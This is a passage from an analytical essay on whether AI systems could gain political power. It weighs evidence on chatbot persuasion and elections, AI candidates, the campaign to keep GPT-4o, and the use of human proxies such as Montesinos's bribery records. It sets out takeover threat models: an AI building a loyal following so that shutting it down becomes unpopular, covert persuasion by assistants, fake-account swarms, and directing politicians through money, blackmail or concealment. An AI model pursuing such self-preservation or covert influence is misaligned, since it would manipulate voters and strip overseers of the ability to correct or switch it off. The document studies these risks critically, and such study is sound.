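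David Rand, a senior author on both 2025 studies, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them. Campaigns are not very good at getting voters to engage. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that when one American campaign texted voters with an AI chatbot in 2026, only 1.7 percent replied, and only 10 to 20 percent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a feature in *Science* in which 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

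Campaigns may also annoy the people they do reach. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them through a person or a chatbot. Respondents judged the contact more harshly when it was meant to change their minds, and also when it came from an AI.

A voter who changes their opinion on an issue may still vote the same way. Someone can decide that a tax is a bad idea and still support the party that introduced it, just as most of Graham and Svolik's respondents stayed with their own party's candidate despite the candidate's undemocratic position. The effects in the experiments were largest for single policies and much smaller when the subject was Trump or Harris, about whom most Americans had made up their minds. Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) cites an analysis of 49 field experiments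 on campaign contact in the United States, which found an average effect of zero on how people voted in general elections.

Conversations with AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behavior. In discussing this work, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the conversations that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that lead to action, and that presenting many facts is less effective at prompting action than at changing opinions. A chatbot that is very good at changing opinions might therefore be only mediocre at getting people to vote.

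Finally, opponents can counter AI persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could strengthen belief as well as weaken it, but a later correction undid the increase. In an election, rival parties can use the same chatbots, and if both sides reach the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out.

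Warnings may help too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that brief instruction about AI makes people harder to persuade. Labeling a message as AI-generated does not seem to be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels made no difference.

### How large a swing AI could produce

A rough estimate of what persuasion could add to a party's share of the vote needs only three numbers:

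net swing = share of voters reached × net share who switch × share of the effect that lasts until the election

Most of the experiments measured ratings, not votes. The table treats a ten-point shift in ratings as ten more people in every hundred voting for the party, and it leaves out any campaign against the chatbot. Both simplifications probably make AI look more persuasive than it would be in an election.

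| Case | Reached | Switch | Lasts | Net swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text messages to every voter, a month before the election | 1.7% | 10% | one third | 0.06 |
| An open conversation with half of all voters, a month before the election | 50% | 10% | one third | 1.7 |
| Eight weeks of covert argument through an assistant that every voter uses | 100% | 1% | all | 1.0 |
| An open conversation with every voter just before the election | 100% | 21% | all | 21.0 |

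The reply rate of 1.7 percent comes from Tadepalli. The first two rows use the shift that Lin and colleagues found in Canada and Poland and how much of it lasted. The last two rows use the results of Velez and colleagues and treat views on one economic policy as if they were votes. The other shares reached are hypothetical, as is the assumption that nothing fades in the last two rows.

A party that starts level with its rival needs a swing of about 5.75 points to win two thirds of the seats under the cube law, and 16.7 points under exact proportional representation. The text messages would produce about a hundredth of the smaller swing, which is about 3,400 voters won over in a country where six million people vote. Open conversations with half the electorate would produce less than a third of the smaller swing, and the covert assistant about a sixth.

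Only the last case has a large enough effect. Suppose each open conversation raised a voter's support for the party by 21 points and the effect didn't fade. To win two thirds of the seats, the party would have to talk to 27 percent of all voters just before the election under the cube law, and 79 percent under proportional representation. A new party that started with no voters would get only 21 percent of the vote even if it talked to everyone.

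Small swings in the vote matter more when a party is already close to the majority it needs. Fidesz had no seat to spare in 2014 or 2018, so a few hundred votes in one tight district could have decided whether it held a constitutional majority. A chatbot could concentrate on such districts instead of trying to reach the whole country.

A campaign might also use AI to divide its opponents. Suppose a party has 40 percent of the vote in every district and its only rival has 60. The party can win by converting just over ten of every hundred voters, or by persuading just over twenty to leave the rival for a third party. The second approach requires persuading twice as many people, but none of them has to vote for a party they dislike. In the experiments on candidates, chatbots argued for one of two front-runners, so the results don't show how well a chatbot could move voters to a third party.

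Effects of the size that researchers have measured could therefore help an established party cross a threshold, but they are far too small to create a majority for an actor that starts with no support.

### Elections from 2023 to 2026

Many commentators predicted that AI-generated falsehoods would do great damage in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence and concluded that commentators had overestimated AI's influence, and that politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more. They argue that most voters have long-standing loyalties, that campaigns struggle to get attention, and that tailoring messages to individuals adds little.

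Much of their evidence concerns ordinary advertising. In one study, researchers showed political ads to two million persuadable American voters on social media for eight months and found only small effects on turnout. In another, researchers removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. These studies are good evidence that more and cheaper ads would change little, but weaker evidence about the effects of long conversations. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Simon, one of the two authors, accepts that AI has since become very good at persuasion, but still thinks that turning this ability into real influence may be harder.

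In Hungary's 2026 campaign, Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated videos against Péter Magyar, including one that made him appear to be planning pension cuts. Fidesz still lost heavily. Nobody knows how it would have done without the videos, but they clearly did not outweigh what voters disliked about the government. Magyar also warned about smears in advance, which is roughly the approach that the experiments on warnings support.

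American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads before the November 2026 midterms, according to Tadepalli. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI ads would have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. But the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and an unpopular party can lose badly even if its ads work. Voters can also ignore an ad made with AI as easily as any other. The campaign barely used the kind of conversations that worked in experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that were still experimenting with AI texting, often to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. The low reply rate to such texts is probably better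 evidence against AI persuasion than the election result is.

Foreign governments have had little success either. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models. The report rated the spread of five operations on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

In all of these cases, people used AI, mostly to produce the same material as before at a lower cost. We can learn little from them about an AI that tried to influence its own users. If a popular assistant slightly favored one party in millions of private conversations, this would not appear in campaign spending records, and a 1-point swing would be hard to distinguish from the usual polling error.

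### Simulated support

An AI could also try to look popular without persuading anyone. In a 2026 policy paper in *Science*, Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues describe "malicious AI swarms", large groups of AI-run accounts that join online communities and coordinate what they post. Each account has its own lasting identity and memory. By agreeing with one another, the accounts can make a rare opinion look common. People often judge what is normal or reasonable by what others seem to think, so the opinion might gradually become widely held.

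The paper describes a danger without measuring an effect. Tadepalli mentions that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China, but doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

Deceiving officials may be easier. In a 2020 experiment, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the rest. Legislators would presumably have ignored emails they recognized as AI-written. On three of the six issues, legislators answered AI-written emails as often as human-written ones, and on the other three the reply rate was about two percentage points lower.

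Public consultations are open to the same abuse, and people abused them even before language models could write convincing letters. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to abolish net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Good Authority's *Millions of fake commenters asked the FCC to end net neutrality* recounts that marketing firms working for the providers made up millions of comments supporting the plan, and that New York's attorney general later made the firms pay $4.4 million. The attorney general also found that one college student had submitted more than seven million fake comments opposing the plan.

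Fake supporters can't vote or hold seats, but they could still affect whether officers and legislators comply with a leader. When these officials try to guess how much support the leader has, they may look at the same messages and online arguments as everyone else, so many fake messages of support might persuade some of them to comply.

The deception would have to work quickly, though, because an election or a rally that nobody attends would expose it. Officials who learn that their mail may be fake will probably start to discount it, including letters from real constituents. That would help incumbents, because citizens would lose one of their few ways to make their opposition felt between elections.

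### Stronger models and a billion users

These results come from early systems, though. A stronger model might persuade far better, or an ordinary one might reach far more people.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that AI persuasion will keep improving at the same rate. If AI beats debaters because it supplies more claims, its advantage will be limited by how fast people can read. It already replies within a second, and nobody can absorb ten thousand words in a fourteen-minute conversation. A superintelligence would need another advantage, such as better arguments or more knowledge about the listener.

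An AI without majority support might be able to create it through persuasion. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them true evidence that it is good for them. A very intelligent AI could be far better than any human at finding such bargains, even without manipulating anyone. Binder treats this as a lower limit on how persuasive AI could become.

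The argument is plausible for individual deals but weaker for a power grab, because a misaligned AI would need people to give up their ability to remove it later, which is rarely in their interest. The AI could still offer a popular policy and conceal what would follow, but opponents can expose this deception.

Linch adds that ethical rules limit the experiments, so they may understate what AI can do. Researchers from Zurich broke such rules when they secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counselor, among others, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. In OpenAI's own test, which used similar arguments but paid people to rate them, the same model had ranked at about the 78th. A misaligned AI would have no reason to be more honest than the Zurich accounts.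 But people on that forum have asked to be persuaded, so this comparison also doesn't test whether an AI could get people to listen.

Linch nevertheless puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broad sense, which includes building relationships and shaping what people pay attention to. He gives more weight to AI's modest effects in the real world than to its victories in experiments.

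The argument from reach is stronger. If a billion people consult a few assistants every week, the companies or AI systems that control those assistants can reach them without texting strangers. The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved opinion by only 1 point in eight weeks, but an assistant could keep persuading its users for years. If the effect accumulated at the same rate, it would pass the 5.75 points needed under the cube law in less than a year.

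The effects of repeated persuasion probably would not keep adding up, because old effects fade while new ones arrive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15 percent of the effect remained after a median of ten months. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 70 percent survives every eight weeks. An assistant that adds 1 point every eight weeks and keeps 70 percent of its earlier gains would approach a ceiling of 1/(1 − 0.7), or a little over 3 points. That would still decide many close elections, but it would not turn an even race into a two-thirds majority. A single conversation months ago is a poor model for an assistant that people use every day, though, and constant repetition might slow the fading and raise the ceiling.

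To change people's views, an assistant also has to be trying to persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models changed people's views when instructed to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. An unintended political leaning in a popular assistant may therefore matter less than many people fear, and deliberate persuasion leaves instructions or behavior that auditors could look for. Competing assistants with different leanings would also partly offset one another's influence.

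None of the experiments covers an AI that controls what people see, for example by ranking search results or choosing the news. Such an AI would not need to convince anyone with an argument. An AI might also benefit from people's attachment to it, or focus on a few powerful individuals instead of the public. Effects averaged over thousands of strangers are weak evidence of how well either would work.

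*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes getting better evidence by giving a model an arbitrary position to promote, comparing it with an unbiased model, and measuring how well people detect the attempt to persuade them. Because a few conversations are unlikely to change a strongly held view, such studies may have to follow people through many conversations over a long time.

Researchers could also repeat Hackenburg and colleagues' design with each new generation of models while holding reply length constant. If persuasion still increased, the length of replies would not be what limits it. The strong claim would become much more credible if an AI produced large and lasting changes in how people voted, among people who had not agreed to take part in an argument and whose usual politicians were free to reply.

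## AI systems as candidates and as objects of loyalty

In the experiments on AI persuasion, chatbots argued for a policy or a human politician, not for themselves. But people could also openly support an AI. They might vote for it, or defend it when a company or a government tried to restrict it, and the AI would then have a constituency of its own.

### The memetic cocoon argument

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes how an AI might build a following. The AI in its scenario understands history and psychology very well but depends on one large data center. If it tried to seize infrastructure, people would probably notice while it was still weak and switch it off. Winning over the few people who run it would not make it safe either, because legislators, foreign governments or an angry public could still force a shutdown. So the AI tries to make restricting it unpopular with as many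 people as possible.

The argument starts from the claim that a society's values determine which limits on AI it will insist on, and that those values can change quickly. The essay's author infers from history that perhaps 25 to 30 percent of the public will readily adopt new and even fanatical beliefs. In the essay's scenario, the AI recruits these people first, using quasi-religious imagery. It tells the middle class a story of economic renewal, and hints to the elite that it will win with or without them, so they had better help.

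Free-speech protections cover the movement while it is small, and companies that profit from engagement have little reason to stop it. Institutions begin to serve it once it is large enough to be worth serving, and powerful people join out of self-interest. Eventually people choose to loosen the restrictions on the AI, without the AI having broken any rule.

The essay gives no source for the 25 to 30 percent. A bloc of that size would be a serious political force, since the AKP won its first parliamentary majority in Turkey with only a somewhat larger share of the vote. But people who adopt new beliefs easily do not all adopt the same ones, and churches, parties and rival AI systems would compete for them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that predicts a superintelligence would recruit followers easily, concedes that religions find adult converts hard to win and have grown mostly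 by other means, such as high birth rates and conquest.

OpenAI once gave way to an AI's admirers, which is some evidence that institutions do this. The essay supports the later steps, in which elites join and societies change their values to suit the AI, only with analogies to human leaders.

The author concedes that the scenario needs a long period in which AI can sway large numbers of people but cannot yet improve itself rapidly or seize infrastructure. If that period lasts only a year or two, AI won't have time to build a movement before it stops needing one.

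The scenario also needs a single dominant system. The author expects slow progress to produce one, because only the largest data centers could then run the best models. That does not seem right, since several companies have very large data centers, and a stall would probably leave them with similar systems and separate groups of admirers. A related problem, raised in the discussion below the essay, is that a legal cap on training compute would prolong the middle period but also let many more developers reach the frontier.

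Another objection is that recruiting followers might be as dangerous for the AI as seizing infrastructure. The author replies that people watch for open threats and are less alert to slow changes in belief, so the AI can always find some small, safe step. This is plausible for a movement of a few thousand people, but one large enough to protect an AI from a government would be hard to miss and would give opponents something to organize against.

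### AI candidates at the ballot

The few AI systems put forward for office have attracted very little support. Steve Endacott, a British businessman, ran for parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024 as "AI Steve". He promised that an AI would talk to voters around the clock and draft policies for 500 human "validators" to check, according to Fox News' *UK parliamentary candidate runs as 'first AI lawmaker' with interactive AI avatar*.

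Endacott won 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3 percent, according to the official result in UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. He came last of eight candidates, behind the satirical Monster Raving Loony Party, which won 257. Euronews (2024) reports that he had won 487 votes as a Conservative in a local election two years earlier.

Victor Miller, a library worker, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in August 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make all his decisions. He had built the chatbot, VIC, on OpenAI's GPT-4, and described himself as its "meat avatar". Thier (2024), in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, reports that Miller finished fourth with 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3 percent, while the incumbent won 6,286. Miller said he had only a handful of friends and relatives, so most of his voters must have been strangers.

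The only comparison over time comes from Tama, a city of 150,000 people near Tokyo, where an "AI mayor" candidacy won about 4,000 votes in 2018. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that the candidacy's support fell to 516 votes in 2022, so any appeal the idea had as a novelty did not last.

Japan's Path to Rebirth party announced an AI as its leader. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor, had founded the party in January 2025 without a policy platform. All 42 of its candidates for the Tokyo assembly lost, as did all ten for the upper house of parliament, according to Jamaica Observer's *Japan political party to install AI leader* (2025). Ishimaru resigned, and Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student in AI, won the contest to succeed him.

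Okumura then declared that the new leader would be an AI. Lau and Asada report in *AI have a dream?* that it would appear as a penguin. According to TRT World, it would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among members, but would not direct their political activities. The party had lost all these races before it chose an AI leader, so the losses are not evidence of how voters regard one.

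In March 2026, an AI called Gaitana IA appeared on the ballot in Colombia for seats in Congress reserved for Indigenous people, though the actual candidates were two people from Indigenous communities. They planned to use the system to collect proposals from citizens and to follow any that at least 100 people approved. Acosta (2026), in *'Gaitana IA'*, reports that it won fewer than 3,000 votes, less than 2 percent of the vote for the Indigenous seat. Gaitana IA's co-founder said that humans led the project and that the software only organized what users told it, so its voters were not choosing an AI to rule them.

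*AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) describes a New Hampshire political fund that planned to use AI behind the scenes in the 2026 US midterms, promoting third-party Senate candidates to take votes from Republicans. For the plan to work, voters have to like those candidates, but they don't have to like the AI or even know about it.

These results are poor measures of what voters think of AI in government, because the candidates were mostly unknown people without an established party, and such candidates usually do badly. To isolate the effect of the AI, we would have to compare them with similar outsiders who ran without one. The results do show that AI in government is not popular enough to make up for the lack of a party, money and reputation.

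### Why the law requires a human office-holder

Officials have consistently treated the human as the candidate. When Miller tried to run under the name VIC, Wyoming's secretary of state objected that a candidate must be a qualified elector, which requires being a real person. The county clerk, Debra Lee, explained in her *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller* (2024) that VIC was not a registered voter and therefore could not run. Wyoming may print the name by which a candidate is generally known, but Miller was not generally known as VIC, so the ballot carried his own name.

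Britain's Electoral Commission likewise said that if Endacott won, he would be the member of parliament, not any AI application he used. Candidates there must be at least 18 and meet a citizenship requirement, and software has no age or nationality. In Japan, Okumura remained the party's formal leader because a party's legal representative must be a natural person, as he acknowledged in remarks reported by The Blaze. Some writers have proposed giving AI systems the vote, which would remove one of these obstacles.

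The requirement has practical reasons. An office-holder signs documents and swears an oath. Courts can fine, disqualify or imprison an office-holder who breaks the law, and voters can reject them at the next election. It is unclear what any of these penalties would mean for a program that someone can copy, edit or replace.

A program may also depend on a company that nobody elected. OpenAI cut off VIC during the campaign because its rules prohibited political campaigning. Miller rebuilt the chatbot on the same service, but if he had been mayor, OpenAI could have interrupted the city's government by closing his account.

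These rules restrict who may hold an office much more than they restrict who makes its decisions. It isn't clear that any rule in Wyoming would have stopped Miller from reading out whatever VIC produced. After losing, he announced a Rational Governance Alliance, in which AI would make an office's decisions while humans served as the "legal and physical intermediaries" that current systems require. An AI therefore needs a willing person more than it needs a change in the law, but that person has to win the election.

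### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest documented movement in defense of an AI system opposed the removal of GPT-4o, which had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts over nine days of that first wave. Two researchers read every post and found that about 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, while 13 percent described relying on it for work or other tasks. Others complained that OpenAI had taken away their choice. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese users expressing similar grief, including one who had cried all morning over the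 loss of a friend.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good in two weeks. This time the users were better organized. More than 22,000 people signed a petition to keep the model, according to razomua.media's *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT-4o*. Users were also planning demonstrations at OpenAI's headquarters and in other cities (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In a press release of 10 February 2026, the movement called itself a global coalition and accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule.

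*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, were written in 38 languages and drew about 58 million views. An AI model sorted them by subject and by the reasons they gave. Of the roughly 23,000 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29 percent appealed to users' rights, such as the right to choose a model. A post could count under two headings. About 11 percent of all the posts clear enough to classify were about the campaign itself, for example posts sharing petitions.

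Much of this was a consumer protest by people defending their own access to something they had paid for. But some supporters made demands on the model's behalf. One petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), was signed by "users, developers, researchers, and companions" and asked OpenAI to release the model publicly. It cited a commitment by Anthropic, a rival developer, to preserve its models and interview them before retiring them. If OpenAI had agreed to a public release, neither it nor a regulator could ever have withdrawn GPT-4o again.

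The campaign is the best evidence for the memetic cocoon argument's claim that supporters can make an AI hard to restrict. A few thousand vocal users helped delay GPT-4o's retirement by six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. There is no sign that GPT-4o planned any of this. OpenAI had trained it to be pleasant to talk to, and the loyal following was a side effect.

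The second attempt failed partly because OpenAI knew how few people were involved. OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure understates the model's appeal, because free users could no longer select it. Even so, the company could see that the protesters did not represent most of its customers. But President Cartes of Paraguay had reason to think many more people agreed with the protesters in his capital.

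### People who act for an AI persona

A smaller number of people go beyond defending a product and act on what they believe an AI wants. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points to cases of "AI psychosis", an informal term for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Some of these people have behaved uncharacteristically to serve the interests of an AI persona, a character that the chatbot adopts and that users sometimes spread to others. A few damaged their lives in return for little more than the belief that they were historically important.

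The essay concludes that a superintelligence could easily summon "vast hordes" of helpers. But it gives no count of cases, says the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, and only supposes that smarter models will reach everyone else. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on surveys in 70 countries, one in seven people said a friend had had reality-distorting experiences from using AI. That is a large share, but several people can have the same friend in mind, and losing touch with reality is different from working for an AI.

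A reader of the essay proposes a version that needs far fewer people. A likable AI attracts several talented people who would never otherwise have met, and they trust one another because they all trust the AI. Five people with complementary skills might then, for example, get the AI into a politician's favor or discredit its critics. The same reader admits that security experts and engineers seem unusually resistant to attachment to chatbots, and that most of the devoted users they had come across were older and about four fifths were women. These are one person's impressions, but they suggest that the people who love an AI are often not the ones who would be most useful to a scheming AI.

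### Trust in chatbots and trust in politicians

Surveys seem to show far more support for AI than elections do. The *Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the same research differently: 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. If these were separate questions, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be from 30 to 58 percent, depending on how much the two groups overlapped.

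In one round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 38 percent of participants thought AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. The round had about 1,058 participants from 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, so it provides almost no information about any particular electorate.

Older research found less enthusiasm, but still a good deal. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries, in which 25 percent favored letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In a 2024 study, more than 60 percent of participants would accept a system that gave AI a quarter of the weight in decisions and politicians the rest. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) found that people in Britain and Japan were fairly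 open to AI in routine administration, but less so when decisions were complex or required discretion.

In a survey, a quarter of Europeans were willing in principle to let an AI make national decisions, but only 0.3 percent of voters in Brighton chose AI Steve. One reason is that survey respondents gave up nothing by saying yes and didn't have to compare the AI with an opponent. Voters in an election choose among particular candidates with parties and policies, and Graham and Svolik found that party loyalty is strong. Brighton's voters could choose an AI only by giving up their say in the contest between the Greens and Labour.

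People also judge chatbots and politicians on different work. A chatbot helps one user at a time and rarely has to refuse one person to help another, while a politician who raises a tax or closes a hospital has to disappoint somebody. An AI that governed would have to make the same choices as the politician, and it would probably lose some of the public's trust when it set its first budget.

If 28 percent of people trust elected officials, many people must vote for candidates they don't trust. The *Index* also found that only about 34 percent trusted AI companies, and an opponent of any AI candidate would surely bring up the company that built it.

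### The distance to a seat in parliament

Another Japanese party, Team Mirai, has turned interest in AI into seats by running human candidates who use AI to consult voters. Schneier on Security's *Team Mirai and Democracy* (2026) reports that it won nearly four million votes and eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, or about 360,000 votes per seat. Its founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, had started less than two years earlier with a run for governor of Tokyo, in which he came fifth with more than 150,000 votes.

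Team Mirai built an organization between those elections. Anno won a seat in the upper house in 2025, which brought the party about $1 million in public money, and he used it to hire engineers. Before the 2026 vote, the party's app for volunteers recorded about 100,000 campaign actions per day. The party also used an AI system to collect more than 6,000 policy suggestions from the public, and people then decided which to adopt.

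The campaign for GPT-4o had a hashtag, petitions and some planned demonstrations. Its 22,000 signatures came from around the world and were fewer than the 28,809 votes the Green winner received in a single UK constituency, Brighton Pavilion. Even in the Netherlands, which has one of the lowest barriers to entering a national parliament, a party needs about 70,000 votes for one seat. No group loyal to an AI has shown that it could win that many votes in one country.

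### Whether these followings could grow

The best reason to expect growth is that many people are already attached to AI. In the *Global Dialogues Index*, 67 percent of respondents used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 15 percent did so daily. About 36 percent had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, and 11 percent would consider a romantic relationship with one. If one in a hundred of the people who seek daily support became politically active, their movement would be much larger than #keep4o. Team Mirai's rise also shows that a new party with a capable organizer can win voters quickly, and AI systems may become good at organizing.

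A developer might also encourage such a movement. A reader of *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* expects at least one AI company to try to turn public opinion in its favor, and thinks groups that advocate personhood for AI would be early targets. The reader also suggests that developers could promise to archive models instead of keeping them running. People who love a model would then have less reason to fear its destruction and oppose a shutdown.

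But these attachments are to a particular model, or to the character it plays in a user's own conversations, so the admirers of one system have little reason to vote for another. Companies can also win many of them over with a replacement. OpenAI says that complaints about GPT-4o's removal led it to make later models warmer, and that most usage moved to them. Posts under the hashtag declined after GPT-4o's final retirement.

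A party devoted to an AI would also face strong opposition. In the *Index*, 87 percent of respondents feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI, and 73 percent supported actively discouraging such attachment. Many of these respondents use AI but might still vote against anyone who campaigned on loyalty to it.

On present evidence, an AI's admirers are very unlikely to win it a legislative majority, but they might protect it from being switched off. They would need fewer people for that, and could find allies who felt no affection for the AI. In Lai's study, some users of GPT-4o objected to losing it because they had built a business around it. If a hospital or a payroll office came to depend on one model, its managers would also have reason to oppose a shutdown.

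## Borrowing support by working through human politicians

An AI with too little popular support to win a seat might still use the support of a politician who holds one. Votes put the politician in office, and the office gives the politician's signature legal force. Anyone who decides what the politician signs can use both the support and the legal authority without running for election or meeting the legal requirements for office. Such a politician is a human proxy, meaning a person who holds office or influence and acts, knowingly or not, for someone else or for an AI.

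Several unelected people have governed through proxies, and one of them kept receipts for the payments. Their cases are the best evidence on how little it can cost to borrow a politician's popular support and how suddenly the arrangement can end.

### Advice, money, blackmail and concealed direction

A sponsor can influence a politician through advice, money, blackmail or concealed direction. The first three differ mainly in what the politician loses by saying no. A politician who ignores advice loses little, though one who depends on an adviser may seldom want to. Refusing money can mean losing an income or a campaign, and defying a blackmailer can mean disgrace or prison.

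Under concealed direction, the politician doesn't know that a sponsor is influencing their decisions, so they can't refuse, demand more in return, or threaten to talk. An aide who chooses which memos reach a minister, or a drafter who adds a clause to a long bill, can obtain decisions that the minister believes are their own. But the sponsor can't give orders, and has to arrange things so that the politician wants the outcome the sponsor is after.

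### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos used money, blackmail and advice to run Peru in the 1990s. The army had expelled him on charges of selling secrets, and he had worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. President Alberto Fujimori, a newcomer without a party organization, then made him an adviser and the informal head of the national intelligence service. Montesinos used to boast that Fujimori was "completely malleable".

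Montesinos made the people he bribed sign receipts and sometimes contracts, and he filmed them taking the cash. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), McMillan and Zoido used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was a third term for Fujimori.

| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
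| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| The three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because many of their receipts are missing.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to join it, and five more to stay in their own parties as informants. One of the twelve signed a promise to take instructions directly from Montesinos for the full five-year term. McMillan and Zoido think Montesinos bought two more votes than the 61 he needed so that no single defector could demand more money by threatening to leave.

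Montesinos could bribe legislators cheaply because he needed only ten of the 69 opposition members, and if one asked for too much he could approach another. But he needed every widely watched television channel, since a single one that reported the truth could have made the other channels' bribes useless. Each owner could therefore hold out for a large share of what control was worth to Montesinos.

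McMillan and Zoido add that television was the stronger check. Citizens can stop a government that breaks the rules only if they act together, and each will act only if they expect others to. A broadcast tells everyone about the violation and that others have heard about it too. In this account, controlling the courts without controlling television would have been useless to Montesinos.

The prices are an imperfect measure of importance, because the owners were also much richer than the judges and legislators, and a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them. Still, Montesinos spent about ten times as much on television as on the opposition in Congress. He also gave it much of his own time, meeting the owners daily to plan the evening news.

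The low price of a legislator also depended on the seats Fujimori had already won. Someone with no party would have had to recruit half the chamber, including many members who did not want to sell, and the price would have risen with each purchase. At the average price actually paid, all 61 votes would have cost little more than $1 million a month, and Montesinos's bookkeeper estimated that $8 million to $9 million a month was reaching the intelligence service by 2000. But much of that money came from the intelligence budget and the ministries, which Montesinos could draw on only because voters had elected Fujimori.

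No court would have enforced these bargains, so Montesinos paid monthly to give people a reason to stay loyal, and he kept the tapes, which could ruin anyone who turned on him. The tapes could have ruined Fujimori too, so the president could not safely dismiss Montesinos. He also had films to use against other targets, from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras.

In September 2000, an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying a legislator $15,000 to change parties. Montesinos had not bribed Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of viewers, and it showed the tape repeatedly. The bribed channels then broadcast it too, despite his threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and more than 1,400 people faced criminal charges.

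### How Plahotniuc gained a majority and lost it

Montesinos added seats to a party that had nearly won a majority. In Moldova, the businessman Vladimir Plahotniuc started with far fewer seats. *Moldovan Billionaire Plahotniuc Gaining More Political Power* reports that in October 2015 his Democratic Party had 19 of the 101 seats in parliament, a long-time ally's party had 13, and he had taken four deputies from a rival, so he was still fifteen votes short of a majority.

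He found them within a few months. Socor's *Sales and Purchases in Moldova's Parliamentary Marketplace* reports that the Democratic Party grew from 19 seats to 57 that winter through "acquisitions" from other parties. The 57 probably include allies who also voted for the new government. Even so, he had gained control of parliament without another election, though his party had started with less than a fifth of the seats.

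Parliament's new majority nominated Plahotniuc for prime minister in January 2016, but the president rejected him, citing doubts about his integrity. The post went instead to Pavel Filip, a member of Plahotniuc's party, according to GeoHistory's *Moldovan Politics*. Filip held the legal powers, but Plahotniuc still ran the government. Good Authority reports that Plahotniuc led Moldova's delegations to Brussels and Washington in 2017.

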